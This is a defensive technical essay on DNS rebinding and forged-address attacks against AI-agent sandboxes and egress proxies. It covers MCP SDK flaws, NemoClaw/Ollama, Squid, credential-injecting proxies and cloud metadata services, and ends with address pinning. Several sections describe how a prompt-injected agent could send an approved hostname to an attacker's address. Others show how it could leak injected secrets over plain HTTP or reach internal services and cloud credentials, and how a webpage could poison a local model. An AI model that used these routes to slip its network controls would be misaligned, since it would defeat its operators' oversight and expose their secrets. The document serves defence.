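The idea is about as old as programs in web pages. *Java Security* (Dean, Felten and Wallach, 1996) describes an attack using applets, small Java programs that a page supplied and the browser ran. An applet was supposed to connect only to the server it came from. To enforce this, Netscape's browser looked up all the addresses of that server and of the host the applet wanted to reach, and allowed the connection if the two lists shared any address. An attacker's DNS server could answer the second lookup with both the home server's address and the address of a machine behind the visitor's firewall. Because the lists overlapped, the browser let the applet connect to that machine.

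As a remedy, the CERT Coordination Center (1996), which publishes security warnings, advised a form of pinning in which Java would record the numeric address the applet had actually come from and allow connections only to that address.

By 2007, browsers kept DNS answers for a while, but plug-ins such as Java and Flash did their own lookups. That year, Jackson and colleagues showed that an attacker could give the browser one address and the plug-in another. One variant closely resembles the problem with agent proxies. A browser behind an HTTP proxy fetched an applet by hostname, so the proxy did the lookup. When the applet opened its own connection, Java looked up the name again and could receive a different address.

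The researchers ran an advertisement for three nights. It contained a Flash movie that used rebinding to fetch a document from a machine in their laboratory, and visitors didn't have to click on anything. The attack worked in 30,636 of the 44,301 showings where the browser had the right version of Flash. Each showing cost $0.0005, and 54% of all showings produced a successful attack from a new IP address. At that rate, 100,000 addresses would take about 185,000 showings and cost about $93, which is the basis of the paper's figure of less than $100. The attacker's control ended when the visitor left the page, and the median showing lasted 32 seconds.

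According to the timeline in Stanford Security Lab's *Protecting Browsers from DNS Rebinding Attacks* (2007), Sun fixed Java that October and Adobe fixed Flash in December. These fixes stopped the most powerful version of the attack, in which a page could open any kind of network connection, but not the ordinary version, which uses web requests. Twelve years after the advertisement, Afek and colleagues used rebinding to make home routers open a port to the outside. The attack worked on 75% of the routers they tested from Internet providers in their region.

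### The MCP TypeScript SDK

Developers who use AI agents often run small web services on their own machines, and the browser attack works on those too. For example, the flaw CVE-2025-66414 was that the official TypeScript software development kit for MCP included protection against rebinding but left it off by default. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025), which reproduces the advisory, describes a developer running an MCP server over HTTP on localhost without authentication. A malicious website could send requests to that server and use its tools as if it were the developer. Servers that communicate through standard input and output, with no network port, were not affected.

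At least one survey, *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026), reverses the direction of this flaw in its case study. It describes an MCP client that connects to an attacker's hostname, looks it up again later and reaches an internal service, which would be an outbound flaw like those in PraisonAI. The advisory describes a browser connecting to an MCP server, and an earlier passage in the survey has this right. A reader of the case study might pin the addresses used by MCP clients and leave the local server open to every website the developer visits.

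The fix is for the server to check the Host header, which contains the hostname from the URL the browser requested. After rebinding, the request arrives at localhost with the attacker's hostname in this header, so the server can reject it. A script in a web page can't forge the Host header. Since version 1.24.0, the SDK turns the check on by default for servers that developers create with its standard function and bind to localhost. Developers with a custom setup have to add the check themselves, even after upgrading.

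Other MCP SDKs had the same weakness. OSV's *GHSA-89vp-x53w-74fx* (2026) covers the Rust SDK and lists related advisories for TypeScript, Python, Go and Java. In July 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-63118* (2026) reported it in the Ruby SDK, which did not check the Host header or the Origin header (which identifies the site a request came from).

### NVIDIA NemoClaw

NemoClaw, NVIDIA's tool for running the OpenClaw agent in a sandbox, can use Ollama, a program that runs language models on the developer's computer. Doussot (2024) had already reported a rebinding flaw in Ollama in *Technical Advisory*. Ollama's developers introduced a Host check in response and fixed the flaw in version 0.1.29.

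Itach and Luz (2026), in *Drive-By Agent Hijacking*, found that NemoClaw's configuration switched off Ollama's Host check. NemoClaw's sandbox runs in a container, which couldn't reach Ollama at its usual loopback address, so NemoClaw started Ollama on 0.0.0.0, which makes it listen on every network interface. Ollama skips the Host check whenever it listens on a non-loopback address.

The remaining check, on the Origin header, allowed any request whose Origin matched its Host. After rebinding, both headers contain the attacker's hostname, so they match. A service has to compare these headers with a fixed list of expected names, because comparing them with each other shows only that the page and the request use the same hostname. Ollama also allowed requests with no Origin header, and browsers often omit that header from simple page fetches.

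Ollama's interface has no password, so a web page that got past these checks had full control of it. Itach and Luz used that control to plant hidden instructions in the agent's model, and the instructions persisted across later conversations. *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that they tested the whole attack in Firefox on a Mac, and that nobody had reported real-world use as of 25 August.

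The flaw is CVE-2026-65105, but the short description in Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-65105* mentions only access without authentication, so a search for rebinding flaws could miss it. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) notes that NVIDIA lists version 0.0.25 for Linux as both affected and fixed. Luz told The Hacker News that version 0.0.35 fixed the problem on macOS and Linux. At that time, the Windows installation had a warning but no fix.

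Pinning in the agent's outbound proxy wouldn't have prevented either of these attacks, because the browser looks up the attacker's hostname and connects to the local service without going through that proxy. The Host check only stops browsers. Another device on the same network could connect to NemoClaw's Ollama directly and send any Host header. NVIDIA's documentation now describes a safer arrangement for most machines, in which Ollama listens on its loopback address again and a separate proxy requires a token before forwarding requests from the network.

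## When the agent supplies the address

DNS rebinding requires an attacker who controls the DNS answers for an approved hostname. A transparent proxy can have the same gap without any DNS attack, because a program inside the sandbox can normally decide which address to use for a hostname. It can edit the local hosts file, query a resolver it chooses, or skip the lookup and connect directly to an IP address.

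Suppose the allowlist contains only files.partner.example, and a prompt injection has taken control of the agent. A program in the sandbox opens a connection to 198.51.100.7, an attacker's server, and writes files.partner.example in the Server Name Indication (SNI) field of its first TLS message. The proxy intercepts the connection, reads the name and approves it. If the proxy then forwards the traffic to the address the program chose, the attacker receives it. If the program chooses 10.0.0.5 instead, it reaches the internal service.

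An exact allowlist makes rebinding hard, but it doesn't help here, because any program can write "github.com" in a field.

The proxy should treat the client's address as untrusted input, as it would a URL or a header, because approving a hostname doesn't show that the address sent with it is correct. The proxy can discard the address, check it against a recorded DNS lookup, or give the sandbox invented addresses that serve only as labels for hostnames.

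### Squid and the opposite mistake

Squid, a long-established open-source web proxy, had a flaw of this kind in its interception mode. OSV's *CVE-2009-0801* (2009) describes how Squid chose the server for an intercepted request from the HTTP Host header alone, ignoring the address the client was trying to reach. Ignoring that address made Squid vulnerable, although a proxy for agents ought to do so.

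Browser plug-ins such as Flash and Java could write their own HTTP requests, and the browser checked only that an applet was contacting the IP address it had come from. A hostile applet could connect to that address but name another site in the Host header. The Squid proxy would then fetch the named site, which might be on the company's intranet, because it connected by name even though the browser had approved only the address. An agent's proxy makes the reverse mistake if it approves a name and then connects by address.

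Suppose a name-based proxy is added behind a firewall that permits the agent's connections by address. If the proxy then resolves the hostname to a new address, the firewall's decision no longer covers the connection, so the proxy has to apply the address rules again.

Squid (2011) announced a fix in version 3.2.0.11, more than two years after the flaw became public, and offered no patches for older versions because their design made the change too hard. Since then, as Jeffries (2011), in *Squid is available*, explained, Squid has compared the client's destination address with the DNS entries for the name in the Host header. Its response to a mismatch depends on a setting called host_verify_strict, which Squid documents as follows:

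| Request | Setting off (the default) | Setting on |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepted HTTP request that fails the comparison | Logs a warning, doesn't cache the reply, and sends the request to the client's original address | Refuses with a 409 (conflict) error |
| Intercepted CONNECT request that fails the comparison | Refuses with a 409 error | Refuses with a 409 error |
| Request from a client that knows about the proxy | No check | Also compares the Host header with the destination and the requested URL |

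For intercepted HTTPS, Squid can generate a CONNECT request from the name in the TLS greeting. Squid's *Host header forgery detected* explains that Squid stops the TLS connection if this name doesn't resolve to the destination address.

The default makes sense for the people Squid was meant to protect. A forged request goes only to the server that the browser had already approved, so the applet gains nothing. But if an operator guarding an agent has rules that approve plain HTTP by hostname, the default sends a mismatched request to the address the agent chose. That operator should turn the setting on and accept the false alarms described below.

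### Discarding the address

The simplest way to follow the rule is never to use the agent's address:

1. The proxy accepts the intercepted connection and reads the first data.
2. It takes the hostname from the TLS greeting or the Host header.
3. It checks the hostname against the allowlist.
4. It looks up the hostname through a resolver that the operator chose.
5. It checks the resulting address and connects to it.

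In the example, the program dials 198.51.100.7 and names files.partner.example. The proxy connects to 203.0.113.10, so the false address achieves nothing.

For its domain allowlist, Modal, a cloud company that rents out sandboxes, matches the name in the TLS greeting and resolves that name itself "rather than trusting the destination IP the Sandbox picked", according to its *Networking and security*. Tensorlake's *Updating egress policies on running sandboxes* describes a similar proxy, which reads the TLS or Host name, resolves it and then applies its checks. Gondolin goes further for web traffic. Its host program decrypts the request and makes a new one, resolving the name "from scratch", in Gondolin's words, so the sandbox's own DNS results don't affect the new request.

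A transparent proxy can't read a hostname until it has accepted the connection, so a blocked connection may appear to a program to have opened successfully. *Internet access*, from the documentation of E2B, another sandbox provider, warns users about this and advises them to check for a reply from the server before concluding that traffic got through.

It's worth checking that a product discards the address. Vercel, a web-hosting company, also runs sandboxes for agents. In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, Tuttle (2026) explains that Vercel's firewall keeps each connection's original destination address, checks the TLS name against the domain rules and the address against the address rules, and connects the program "directly to its destination". Those two checks don't tie the name to the address, since each could pass on its own. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* states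 that traffic flows only to endpoints that serve the allowed name, so presumably a further step ties them together, but Tuttle doesn't describe it. An operator can test whether the firewall does this by connecting to a harmless server of their own with an approved name in the TLS greeting.

For web traffic, discarding the address is probably the best default. The proxy doesn't need to remember earlier lookups, and stale records can't cause errors. But this works only if the proxy can find a hostname in the traffic.

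### Matching the address against a recorded lookup

Some proxies do connect to the agent's address, but only after confirming that a DNS lookup produced it:

1. The proxy intercepts the sandbox's DNS queries and forwards permitted ones to a resolver.
2. When an answer comes back, the proxy records the hostname, the addresses and the TTL, then passes the answer on.
3. The program connects to an address.
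4. The proxy looks for an unexpired record that ties this address to an allowed hostname.
5. If the traffic itself contains a hostname, the proxy checks that too.
6. It connects to the address, or refuses.

There is no further lookup after step 4, so a DNS change can't redirect the connection.

microsandbox, an open-source tool that runs agents' code in small virtual machines, works this way. Under a rule that allows example.com, microsandbox's *DNS* explains, a program can connect to an address only if that address came back in answer to a lookup for example.com from the same sandbox. Editing the hosts file doesn't help the program, because the edit produces no record. isorun's *Network filtering* makes the same point about its own sandbox, which also watches DNS answers from outside: such changes affect only the guest's view.

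For TLS traffic, microsandbox requires both a matching name in the greeting and a recorded answer. Two tests in its source code show why. In the first, which is the attack from the start of this section, the greeting contains an allowed name under pythonhosted.org, but the proxy refuses the connection because the sandbox has never looked up that name. In the second, the sandbox has looked up pypi.org, Python's package index, and received an address on a shared content network. The program then connects to that address with evil.com in the greeting. The proxy refuses because the greeting names a different site, even though the address is on record for an allowed name.

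The guarantee is weaker for other traffic. If the first byte can't start a TLS greeting, or no server name arrives within five seconds, microsandbox decides by the DNS record alone. It doesn't read the Host header of a plain HTTP request. An operator who allows plain HTTP to one site on a shared address has therefore allowed it to every site at that address.

Matching also depends on who chose the DNS server. A program can send a query to a particular server, and microsandbox forwards it if the network policy allows that destination. If microsandbox records the answer like any other, a program allowed to query any server on the Internet can query an attacker's server, which can return 198.51.100.7 as the address of files.partner.example. The agent would then have indirectly supplied the recorded address. For strict integrity, microsandbox recommends allowing DNS traffic only to its own gateway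 and intercepting DNS over TLS, an encrypted form of DNS.

DNS over HTTPS, another encrypted form, looks like ordinary web traffic, so microsandbox can't single it out. With an allowlist this does little harm, because microsandbox has no record of an address learned that way and the address matches no domain rule. With a blocklist it leaves a gap, because a connection to an unrecorded address without TLS matches no blocking rule and is allowed by default.

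### Inventing an address for each hostname

A sandbox doesn't need to know any real addresses. The proxy can answer each DNS query with an address it has made up:

1. A program asks for the address of files.partner.example.
2. The proxy's DNS server picks an unused address from a reserved pool, say 10.2.0.7, remembers which hostname it stands for, and returns it.
3. The program connects to 10.2.0.7.
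4. The proxy intercepts the connection and finds the hostname in its own table.
5. It checks the hostname against the allowlist, resolves it for real outside the sandbox, and connects to the result.

If the program dials 198.51.100.7 instead, the table has no entry for that address and the proxy can refuse the connection. A program can still choose which invented address to dial, but that is the same as choosing a hostname, which the proxy checks anyway.

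*Networking*, a documentation page for a sandbox called airlock, describes this arrangement using the address pool 10.2.0.0/16. The same procedure works for HTTP, HTTPS and any other TCP protocol, because the hostname comes from the table rather than the traffic. The host then connects to whatever address the system's resolver returns. So invented addresses stop the agent from supplying a false address, but an approved hostname can still resolve to an internal one.

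Cloudflare (2025) uses the same method at a much larger scale to let corporate customers choose the *source* address of their traffic according to the hostname an employee is visiting. Cloudflare has to choose that address before it sends the first packet, when no hostname is available to read. Its resolver looks up the destination's real address, gives the employee's device a temporary one from 100.80.0.0/16, and later swaps the real one back in. The servers don't share their tables of temporary addresses, so Cloudflare had to ensure that a device's DNS queries and connections reach the same server. Anyone who runs several copies of an agent proxy will have the same problem.

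The choice of address pool can also cause trouble. Lantern's *Five kinds of DNS* reports that browsers treat reserved address ranges as local, and that Chromium blocks a public page from loading images from a local address. If the invented addresses come from a reserved range, images on some sites fail to load for no visible reason. This could affect an agent that drives a browser, but probably not one that only uses command-line tools.

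### Gondolin's DNS modes

Gondolin uses invented addresses too, but by default they don't identify anything. Gondolin's *Network Stack* documents three DNS modes, of which the "synthetic" one has two variants:

| Mode | Answer the sandbox receives | Where the query goes | What the sandbox can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, shared address (default) | 192.0.2.1 or 2001:db8::1 for almost every name | Nowhere, since the host answers it | HTTP and HTTPS |
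| Synthetic, per host | A different invented address for each hostname | Nowhere, since the host answers it | HTTP and HTTPS, plus SSH and mapped TCP if the operator enables them |
| Trusted | A real answer | Only to resolvers the host trusts, whichever one the program addressed | HTTP and HTTPS |
| Open | Whatever the chosen server returns | To the address the program chose, with no check that it is a DNS query | HTTP and HTTPS |

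For HTTP and HTTPS, every mode protects the connection target from a false address equally well, because the host applies its policy to the hostname in the request and does its own lookup. This is why the default can give github.com and files.partner.example the same address. The modes differ in how much data a program can leak through DNS itself. In trusted mode, a program can hide data in the names it looks up, and those lookups still reach the DNS servers of whoever owns the domain. Open mode also lets a program send arbitrary data to port 53 on any machine. Synthetic mode blocks both routes.

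SSH, which git often uses to fetch private code, needs the per-host variant. An SSH client's opening line contains a protocol version but no hostname, so the host can identify the destination only by its address. If each hostname has its own address, the host can recover the name, compare it with a separate SSH allowlist and verify the server's key before relaying anything.

Mapped TCP is for services such as a local database. In the example in Gondolin's *SDK*, a connection to the invented address for foo.internal goes to 192.168.0.1:443 if it uses port 42 and to 127.0.0.1:9999 if it uses any other port. The operator sets both targets in advance, so the agent can't change them. But the host relays these connections as raw data, without inspecting them or inserting secrets.

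### Addresses that rotate

Matching has the most trouble with large content networks, which change their addresses often. Squid looks up the hostname itself and compares the result with the address the client dialled. Some networks give different answers to different resolvers, and some rotate addresses each time the TTL expires. A popular domain may also have more addresses than fit in one ordinary DNS reply, so each reply contains only some of them. If the dialled address is missing from Squid's result, an honest client appears to have forged the hostname. The Squid project recommends that the proxy and its clients use the same DNS servers, and warns against using Google's 8.8.8.8 directly because its answers rotate with every query.

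microsandbox avoids most of this because it records the very answer it passed to the program. It may still refuse an honest connection occasionally. According to a comment in the source code of microsandbox, a new answer for a hostname replaces the old one of the same address family. If one program in the sandbox looks up a name and another looks it up a moment later and gets a different address, the first program's address may no longer be on record when it connects. Keeping each answer until its own TTL expires would prevent that.

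A proxy that discards the agent's address avoids this problem because it connects to whatever address its own lookup returns. Squid's documentation for *client_dst_passthru* warns that choosing another server from the Host name can disrupt a stateful exchange between client and server, so Squid normally keeps the client's address once it has verified it. For an agent's proxy, a rare broken session seems acceptable. Invented addresses also hide the rotation from the agent, and they can break sessions in the same way if the proxy looks up the name again for each connection.

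### Two names at one address

Thousands of sites can share one address on a content network, so a record of addresses can't show which site the agent is contacting. If the traffic contains a hostname, the proxy can discard the address and use that name instead. Giving each hostname its own invented address works even for SSH, which doesn't send the hostname.

These measures don't determine which site answers once the connection is open, so domain fronting can still work. Vercel's remedy is to decrypt traffic for the domains where this matters and overwrite the Host header with the allowed name. It also suggests allowing narrow, single-purpose hostnames whose servers don't host anyone else's site.

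### A client that sends only an address

Some programs connect to a literal address and never send a hostname. A proxy that discards addresses then has no hostname to resolve, so it must either refuse the connection or fall back on address rules. Modal blocks such traffic unless the operator has separately allowed the address range. A matching proxy can still find a hostname for the address if the sandbox looked that hostname up earlier. A proxy that uses invented addresses refuses any address that isn't in its table.

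Address rules are a risky fallback. In Vercel's firewall, domain rules don't narrow an allowed address range, so a program can connect directly to any address in the range, without the name filter and without any injected credential. An operator who adds 0.0.0.0/0 to get one tool working has allowed connections to every IPv4 address, whatever the domain list contains.

Encrypted Client Hello, a newer TLS feature, encrypts the real server name and leaves a public one visible, often the content network's own. Modal can read only the public name and blocks the connection unless that name is on the allowlist. Allowing that name would be a mistake, because it would let through any site that uses the same public name to hide its own.

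### A mapping that has expired

Programs often keep an address longer than its TTL permits. A matching proxy will then refuse the connection until the program looks the name up again, which is inconvenient but safe. Keeping the proxy's records past the TTL to avoid these refusals is less safe, because cloud providers reassign addresses, and one that used to belong to files.partner.example may now belong to another customer.

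Invented addresses are risky when they are reused. Cloudflare returns each temporary address to the pool after a short time and may then give it to another hostname, so 65,536 IPv4 addresses can serve far more hostnames. Suppose a program still holds the old address for files.partner.example after the proxy has given it to github.com. The proxy will check github.com, approve it and connect there. This connection complies with the allowlist, but it sends the program's data to the wrong approved service unless the program's certificate verification stops it first.

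The proxy should therefore keep each mapping well past the TTL it gave the sandbox, and wait a while before reassigning a released address. A hostile program can also use up the pool by looking up tens of thousands of made-up names. When that happens, it's safer for the proxy to refuse new lookups than to take back an address that another program may still be using.

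## What a wrong connection target exposes

DNS rebinding and agent-supplied addresses can both make the proxy connect to the wrong machine. The damage depends on which machine it is and what the proxy sends there. An attacker's server can collect a secret intended for another server. An internal service may answer requests that its owners never expected from an agent. A metadata service can return credentials for the operator's cloud account.

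HTTPS protects injected secrets fairly well, but only under conditions that don't always hold. It protects internal services less, and most metadata services use plain HTTP.

### An injected secret

Suppose the proxy adds a secret to requests for files.partner.example, and a false address leads it to 198.51.100.7, the attacker's server. When a TLS connection starts, the server has to present a certificate for the requested hostname and prove that it holds the matching private key. The attacker's server can't do this, so the proxy closes the connection before adding the secret, and the secret doesn't leak.

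This argument is sound if three premises are true:

1. The connection uses TLS.
2. The proxy verifies the server's certificate against the approved hostname.
3. The wrong server can't present a valid certificate for that hostname.

Plain HTTP has no certificates, so whichever machine answers gets the secret.

Even with TLS, the proxy may not verify the certificate properly. Operators sometimes turn verification off to get a service with a self-signed certificate working, then forget to turn it back on. A proxy can also check that a trusted authority signed the certificate without checking which hostname it covers, so an attacker can use a certificate for their own domain. The same attack works if the proxy checks the certificate against a hostname the agent wrote, such as the one in the Host header, and that hostname differs from the approved one.

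The agent won't notice any of these mistakes when the proxy terminates TLS, because it sees only the proxy's own certificate.

Whether the wrong server can get a certificate depends on who controls the hostname's public DNS. A certificate authority will issue a basic certificate to anyone who demonstrates control of a hostname, usually by publishing a value the authority has chosen, either in the DNS or on the web server at that name. The authority looks up the hostname from its own network. An edited hosts file in the sandbox, a false entry in the proxy's DNS cache, or an address the agent made up doesn't affect that lookup. If only the local resolution is false, the attacker can't get a certificate and the secret is safe.

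If the attacker controls the public DNS, the authority's lookup leads to the attacker too. The attacker can then get a genuine certificate within minutes, often for free. This could happen with the expired alias described earlier, where a stranger registers the domain that files.partner.example points to. A CAA record in DNS limits which authorities may issue certificates for a hostname, but the lookup for that record also follows the alias, so the stranger can supply it.

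An attacker in this position can point files.partner.example at their own public server and leave it there, with no need for rebinding. The proxy will verify the certificate and send the secret. Pinning doesn't help because every lookup returns the same address, and refusing internal addresses doesn't help because the address is public. By allowlisting a hostname, the operator has trusted whoever controls it. Certificate authorities publish nearly all of these certificates in public logs, so the partner company could notice one it never requested, though possibly too late.

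The wrong server can also hold a valid certificate legitimately. Suppose the partner company has installed a certificate for *.partner.example on an old test machine. If the proxy connects to an address the agent chose, the agent can send the request to that machine, which will pass certificate verification. The secret stays inside the partner company but may end up in the logs of a badly protected server.

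### Infisical's proxy as a worked example

The credential-injecting proxy in Infisical's *Security & Architecture* adds secrets to both HTTPS and plain HTTP requests. For HTTPS, it verifies the real service's certificate, so a false local DNS answer for files.partner.example makes the connection fail without leaking the secret. However, an attacker who controls the name's public DNS receives the secret.

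For plain HTTP, the proxy has no certificate to check. Infisical intends this mode for internal services without TLS and advises operators to keep those services in the same trusted network as the proxy. This limits who can read the traffic in transit, but the proxy still sends the secret to whatever address its DNS lookup returns.

Public services may be at risk too. Operators use host patterns to specify which services get which secrets. Infisical tells them to leave out the scheme (https://), and a pattern without a port matches any port. These rules don't limit a secret to HTTPS, so an agent under prompt injection could presumably request http://files.partner.example and have the proxy send the secret unencrypted. The proxy rejects an https:// URL that arrives as an ordinary forward-proxy request, to prevent TLS downgrades, but here the agent requests plain HTTP from the start.

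Adding port 443 to the pattern wouldn't fully fix this, since a server can serve plain HTTP on any port. An operator can test for the problem with a dummy secret and their own server. A safer design would record the scheme with each secret and use plain HTTP only where the operator has explicitly allowed it.

The proxy adds no secret to requests for hosts that match no pattern, but by default it still forwards them so that agents can read documentation and install packages. *Security & Architecture* describes no check on the address, so a request to a stranger's hostname that resolves to 10.0.0.5 would apparently reach the internal service, even without DNS rebinding. Infisical's "block" setting is much safer because it rejects unlisted hosts with a 403 error, though a listed hostname could still resolve to the wrong address.

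### An internal service

Many companies let anyone on the network use internal dashboards and databases without a password because they assume outsiders can't get there. A misdirected proxy gives an outsider a way in. A service that requires its own password is much less exposed.

A certificate can't prevent the connection, because the server presents it only after the proxy has opened a TCP connection and the client has sent its TLS greeting. A proxy that verifies certificates stops at this point, so the HTTPS request never reaches the internal service.

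Even a failed connection can help an attacker map the internal network one address at a time, if a closed port, an unresponsive address and a bad certificate produce different errors or delays. The service also receives the TLS greeting. This is usually harmless, but the greeting may include a session identifier that an earlier server chose, so an attacker can sometimes influence a few of its bytes.

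The exposure is much greater with an opaque tunnel, a CONNECT tunnel that the proxy doesn't decrypt. The nono sandbox's filtering proxy handles CONNECT requests this way, and so does Claude Code's built-in proxy, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*.

In such a tunnel, the program in the sandbox runs TLS itself and chooses how to handle a bad certificate. An ordinary program refuses to continue, which protects an honest agent from a false DNS answer. A program under an attacker's control can ignore the certificate or not use TLS at all. The proxy copies whatever it receives, so a tunnel to port 443 can carry plain HTTP or a database protocol if the service on that port understands it.

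An internal service can stop browser-based rebinding by checking the Host header, because a script in a web page can't forge it. But a program in a tunnel writes its own Host header, so it can send the hostname the service expects.

Anthropic suggests that operators who need stronger guarantees replace Claude Code's proxy with one that terminates TLS, mainly because of domain fronting. The new proxy also checks the server's certificate, so that check no longer depends on the agent. It won't protect internal services, however, if it also forwards plain HTTP to them.

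### Credentials from a metadata service

A metadata service returns credentials for the machine that connects to it. If the proxy and the agent run on separate machines, the attacker gets the proxy's cloud permissions, which may be broader than the agent's. Some proxies use their machine's cloud role to fetch the secrets they inject into requests. Stealing that role's credentials could expose every secret the proxy can access, while a request to the wrong server leaks only the secret injected into it.

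In 2019, an intruder used a misconfigured web application firewall at the bank Capital One to get credentials from the metadata service of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and copied personal data on about 106 million people. AWS released a second version of the service, IMDSv2, that November.

According to Microsoft, flaws of this kind have affected hundreds of companies and caused hundreds of millions of dollars in losses.

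The first version of the AWS service answers a simple GET request, the kind a browser makes to load a page. IMDSv2 adds a step:

1. The program sends a PUT request, with a header giving the number of seconds its session should last, up to six hours.
2. The service returns a secret token that works only on that machine.
3. The program includes the token in a header of every later request.

AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that AWS required a PUT request because most misconfigured web firewalls that let outsiders through don't forward PUT requests. Requiring a fixed header would have been simpler, but that doesn't help if the attacker can set headers as well as the URL, which AWS had found many SSRF flaws allow.

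IMDSv2 also does not issue a token if the PUT request contains an X-Forwarded-For header, which many proxies add to record the original caller's address. Finally, AWS limits how far the token can travel. Each network packet carries a counter, called "time to live" (unrelated to DNS caching), that every forwarding device reduces by one. A device discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. By default, the counter starts at one for packets containing the token, so they can't get past a machine that forwards traffic.

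Google's and Microsoft's metadata services require a fixed header in every request. The header is "Metadata-Flavor: Google" according to Google Cloud's *View and query VM metadata*, and "Metadata: true" according to Microsoft's *Azure Instance Metadata Service*. Both services reject any request with an X-Forwarded-For header. Neither requires a token first, so one GET request with the right header is enough. In Google's example, that request returns an access token valid for about an hour.

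These rules work well against a tool that accepts only a URL from the agent, such as PraisonAI's page fetchers, because the agent can't add a header or change the method. On AWS, though, the operator has to turn off version 1 of the metadata service. AWS's *Use the Instance Metadata Service to access instance metadata* states that programs can use either version by default, although some machine images and account settings require version 2. AWS marks credentials with the version that issued them, so an operator who is still switching to version 2 can write policies that reject credentials from version 1.

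### Which metadata protections survive a general proxy

An agent's proxy usually has to let the agent choose methods and headers, because programs that call web APIs need both. An attacker who controls the agent can therefore send the PUT request, read the token and use it, or add the header that Google or Microsoft requires. These rules rely on attackers being unable to do these things.

The metadata service's refusal of requests with an X-Forwarded-For header can still work, since the proxy adds that header after the request has left the agent. Not every proxy adds it, so operators should check. The providers describe rejecting requests that contain the header, whatever its value, so a proxy could send a fixed dummy value to avoid revealing internal addresses to outside servers. AWS documents this refusal only for PUT requests, so it's of little use while version 1 of the metadata service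 is enabled. The proxy can't add a header to requests inside an opaque tunnel.

Limiting tunnels to port 443 blocks the plain HTTP metadata services, which listen on port 80, but Google also has an HTTPS metadata endpoint on some machines. That endpoint requires a client certificate. Google Cloud's *About VM metadata* notes that every process on the machine can read the certificate, so a sandbox on the same machine needs to hide it.

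The hop limit was meant for machines that forward packets, so it doesn't help much when the proxy runs directly on the cloud machine. The token's packets reach the proxy without being forwarded, and the proxy then sends the token to the agent over a separate connection, whose packets have their own hop counters.

A container usually counts as an extra hop, so a hop limit of one can keep the token from an agent that contacts the metadata service directly from its container, or from a proxy that runs in one. But this also breaks legitimate software, and AWS's *Access instance metadata for an EC2 instance* suggests considering a limit of two for containers. Amazon Linux 2023 requires the second version of the service, but its default limit is two, as AWS's *IMDSv2* explains.

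Microsoft has a newer protection that doesn't depend on what the agent writes. *Introducing Metadata Security Protocol (MSP)* (Shaik, 2025) announced its general release on Azure. A Microsoft program inside the virtual machine intercepts each metadata request, identifies the process that sent it and adds a signature. The metadata service rejects requests without a valid signature. Even an agent that chooses every header can't hide that the proxy's process sent the request.

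This helps only if the operator writes an allowlist. According to Microsoft, the default rules let every user on the machine query the metadata service, although Shaik describes access as locked down by default. Under the default rules, a misdirected request from the proxy would get a valid signature like any other request.

If the proxy's machine doesn't need metadata, the simplest protection is to turn off the metadata service, an option listed in AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options*. Otherwise, the operator can give the machine a cloud role with very few permissions, so that an attacker can do little with stolen credentials.

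| Protection | Agent supplies only a URL | Agent sends plain HTTP through the proxy | Agent has an opaque tunnel to port 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required header (Google, Azure) | Works | Fails | Fails |
| IMDSv2 token, with version 1 off | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Refusal of X-Forwarded-For, with version 1 off on AWS | Works if the tool adds the header | Works if the proxy adds the header | Fails |
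| Hop limit of one for the IMDSv2 token | Works only if the tool is an extra hop away | Works only if the proxy is an extra hop away | Works only if the proxy is an extra hop away |
| Azure allowlist that leaves out the connecting program | Works | Works | Works |
| Metadata service turned off | Works | Works | Works |

### Outcomes by harm, scheme and control of the name

The next table assumes that an attacker controls the agent through prompt injection, that the proxy doesn't check addresses, and that the connection has gone to a wrong address. "Honest owner" means that the attacker can falsify the address locally but doesn't control the hostname's public DNS. Controlling the public DNS changes only whether verified HTTPS protects an injected secret. An attacker's certificate doesn't help them reach an internal service over verified HTTPS, because the service doesn't have the certificate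 or its private key.

| Scheme | Who controls the name | Injected secret | Internal service | Cloud credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified HTTPS | Honest owner | Safe, unless the wrong server holds a valid certificate | Connection opens, but the request isn't sent | Safe |
| Verified HTTPS | Attacker | Goes to the attacker's server | Connection opens, but the request isn't sent | Safe |
| Opaque tunnel | Honest owner | None, since the proxy can't insert one | Exposed | Exposed if the proxy allows port 80, unless a protection above still works |
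| Opaque tunnel | Attacker | None, since the proxy can't insert one | Exposed | Exposed if the proxy allows port 80, unless a protection above still works |
| Plain HTTP | Honest owner | Goes to whichever machine answers | Exposed | Exposed, unless a protection above still works |
| Plain HTTP | Attacker | Goes to whichever machine answers | Exposed | Exposed, unless a protection above still works |

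## Pinning the checked address

A program with a gap between check and connection often finds a safe address and then discards it, so the HTTP client has to look up the hostname again. With pinning, the program connects directly to an address it has already checked, which removes the second lookup.

The documentation for ssrfguard, a Python library that pins addresses, lists seven projects that had this flaw in 2026. They include crewAI and AutoGPT, two platforms for building agents, and mcp-atlassian, which connects agents to Atlassian's workplace software. The documentation attributes the flaw to checking functions that don't return the address they tested.

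### The algorithm

In pseudocode, a fetch with a pinned address looks like this:

```
fetch(url):
    scheme, host, port = parse(url)
    if host is not on the allowlist:     refuse

    addresses = resolve(host)            # the only lookup
    if addresses is empty:               refuse
    for each a in addresses:
        if a is internal:                refuse

    for each a in addresses:
        socket = open(a, port)           # a literal address, never a name
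        if socket is open:               stop trying
    if no socket is open:                refuse

    if scheme is https:
        start TLS with server name = host
        if the certificate is not valid for host:   refuse
    send the request with Host header = host
```

If the URL already contains an IP address, `resolve` returns it unchanged and the program tests it like any other. A proxy that injects secrets adds them just before the last line, after verifying the certificate. "Internal" here means any address range the operator refuses.

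This closes the gap because the program connects only to addresses that have passed the test. When the first loop finishes, every address on the list has passed, and the second loop takes its address from the same list. Opening a socket to a literal address involves no lookup, so a DNS change after the first lookup can't affect which address the program connects to.

An attacker whose DNS server answers at random succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *p*) against a program that looks up the name twice. The probability is zero against a program that looks up the name once and connects to the address it checked, because the program refuses an internal address and connects only to a public one.

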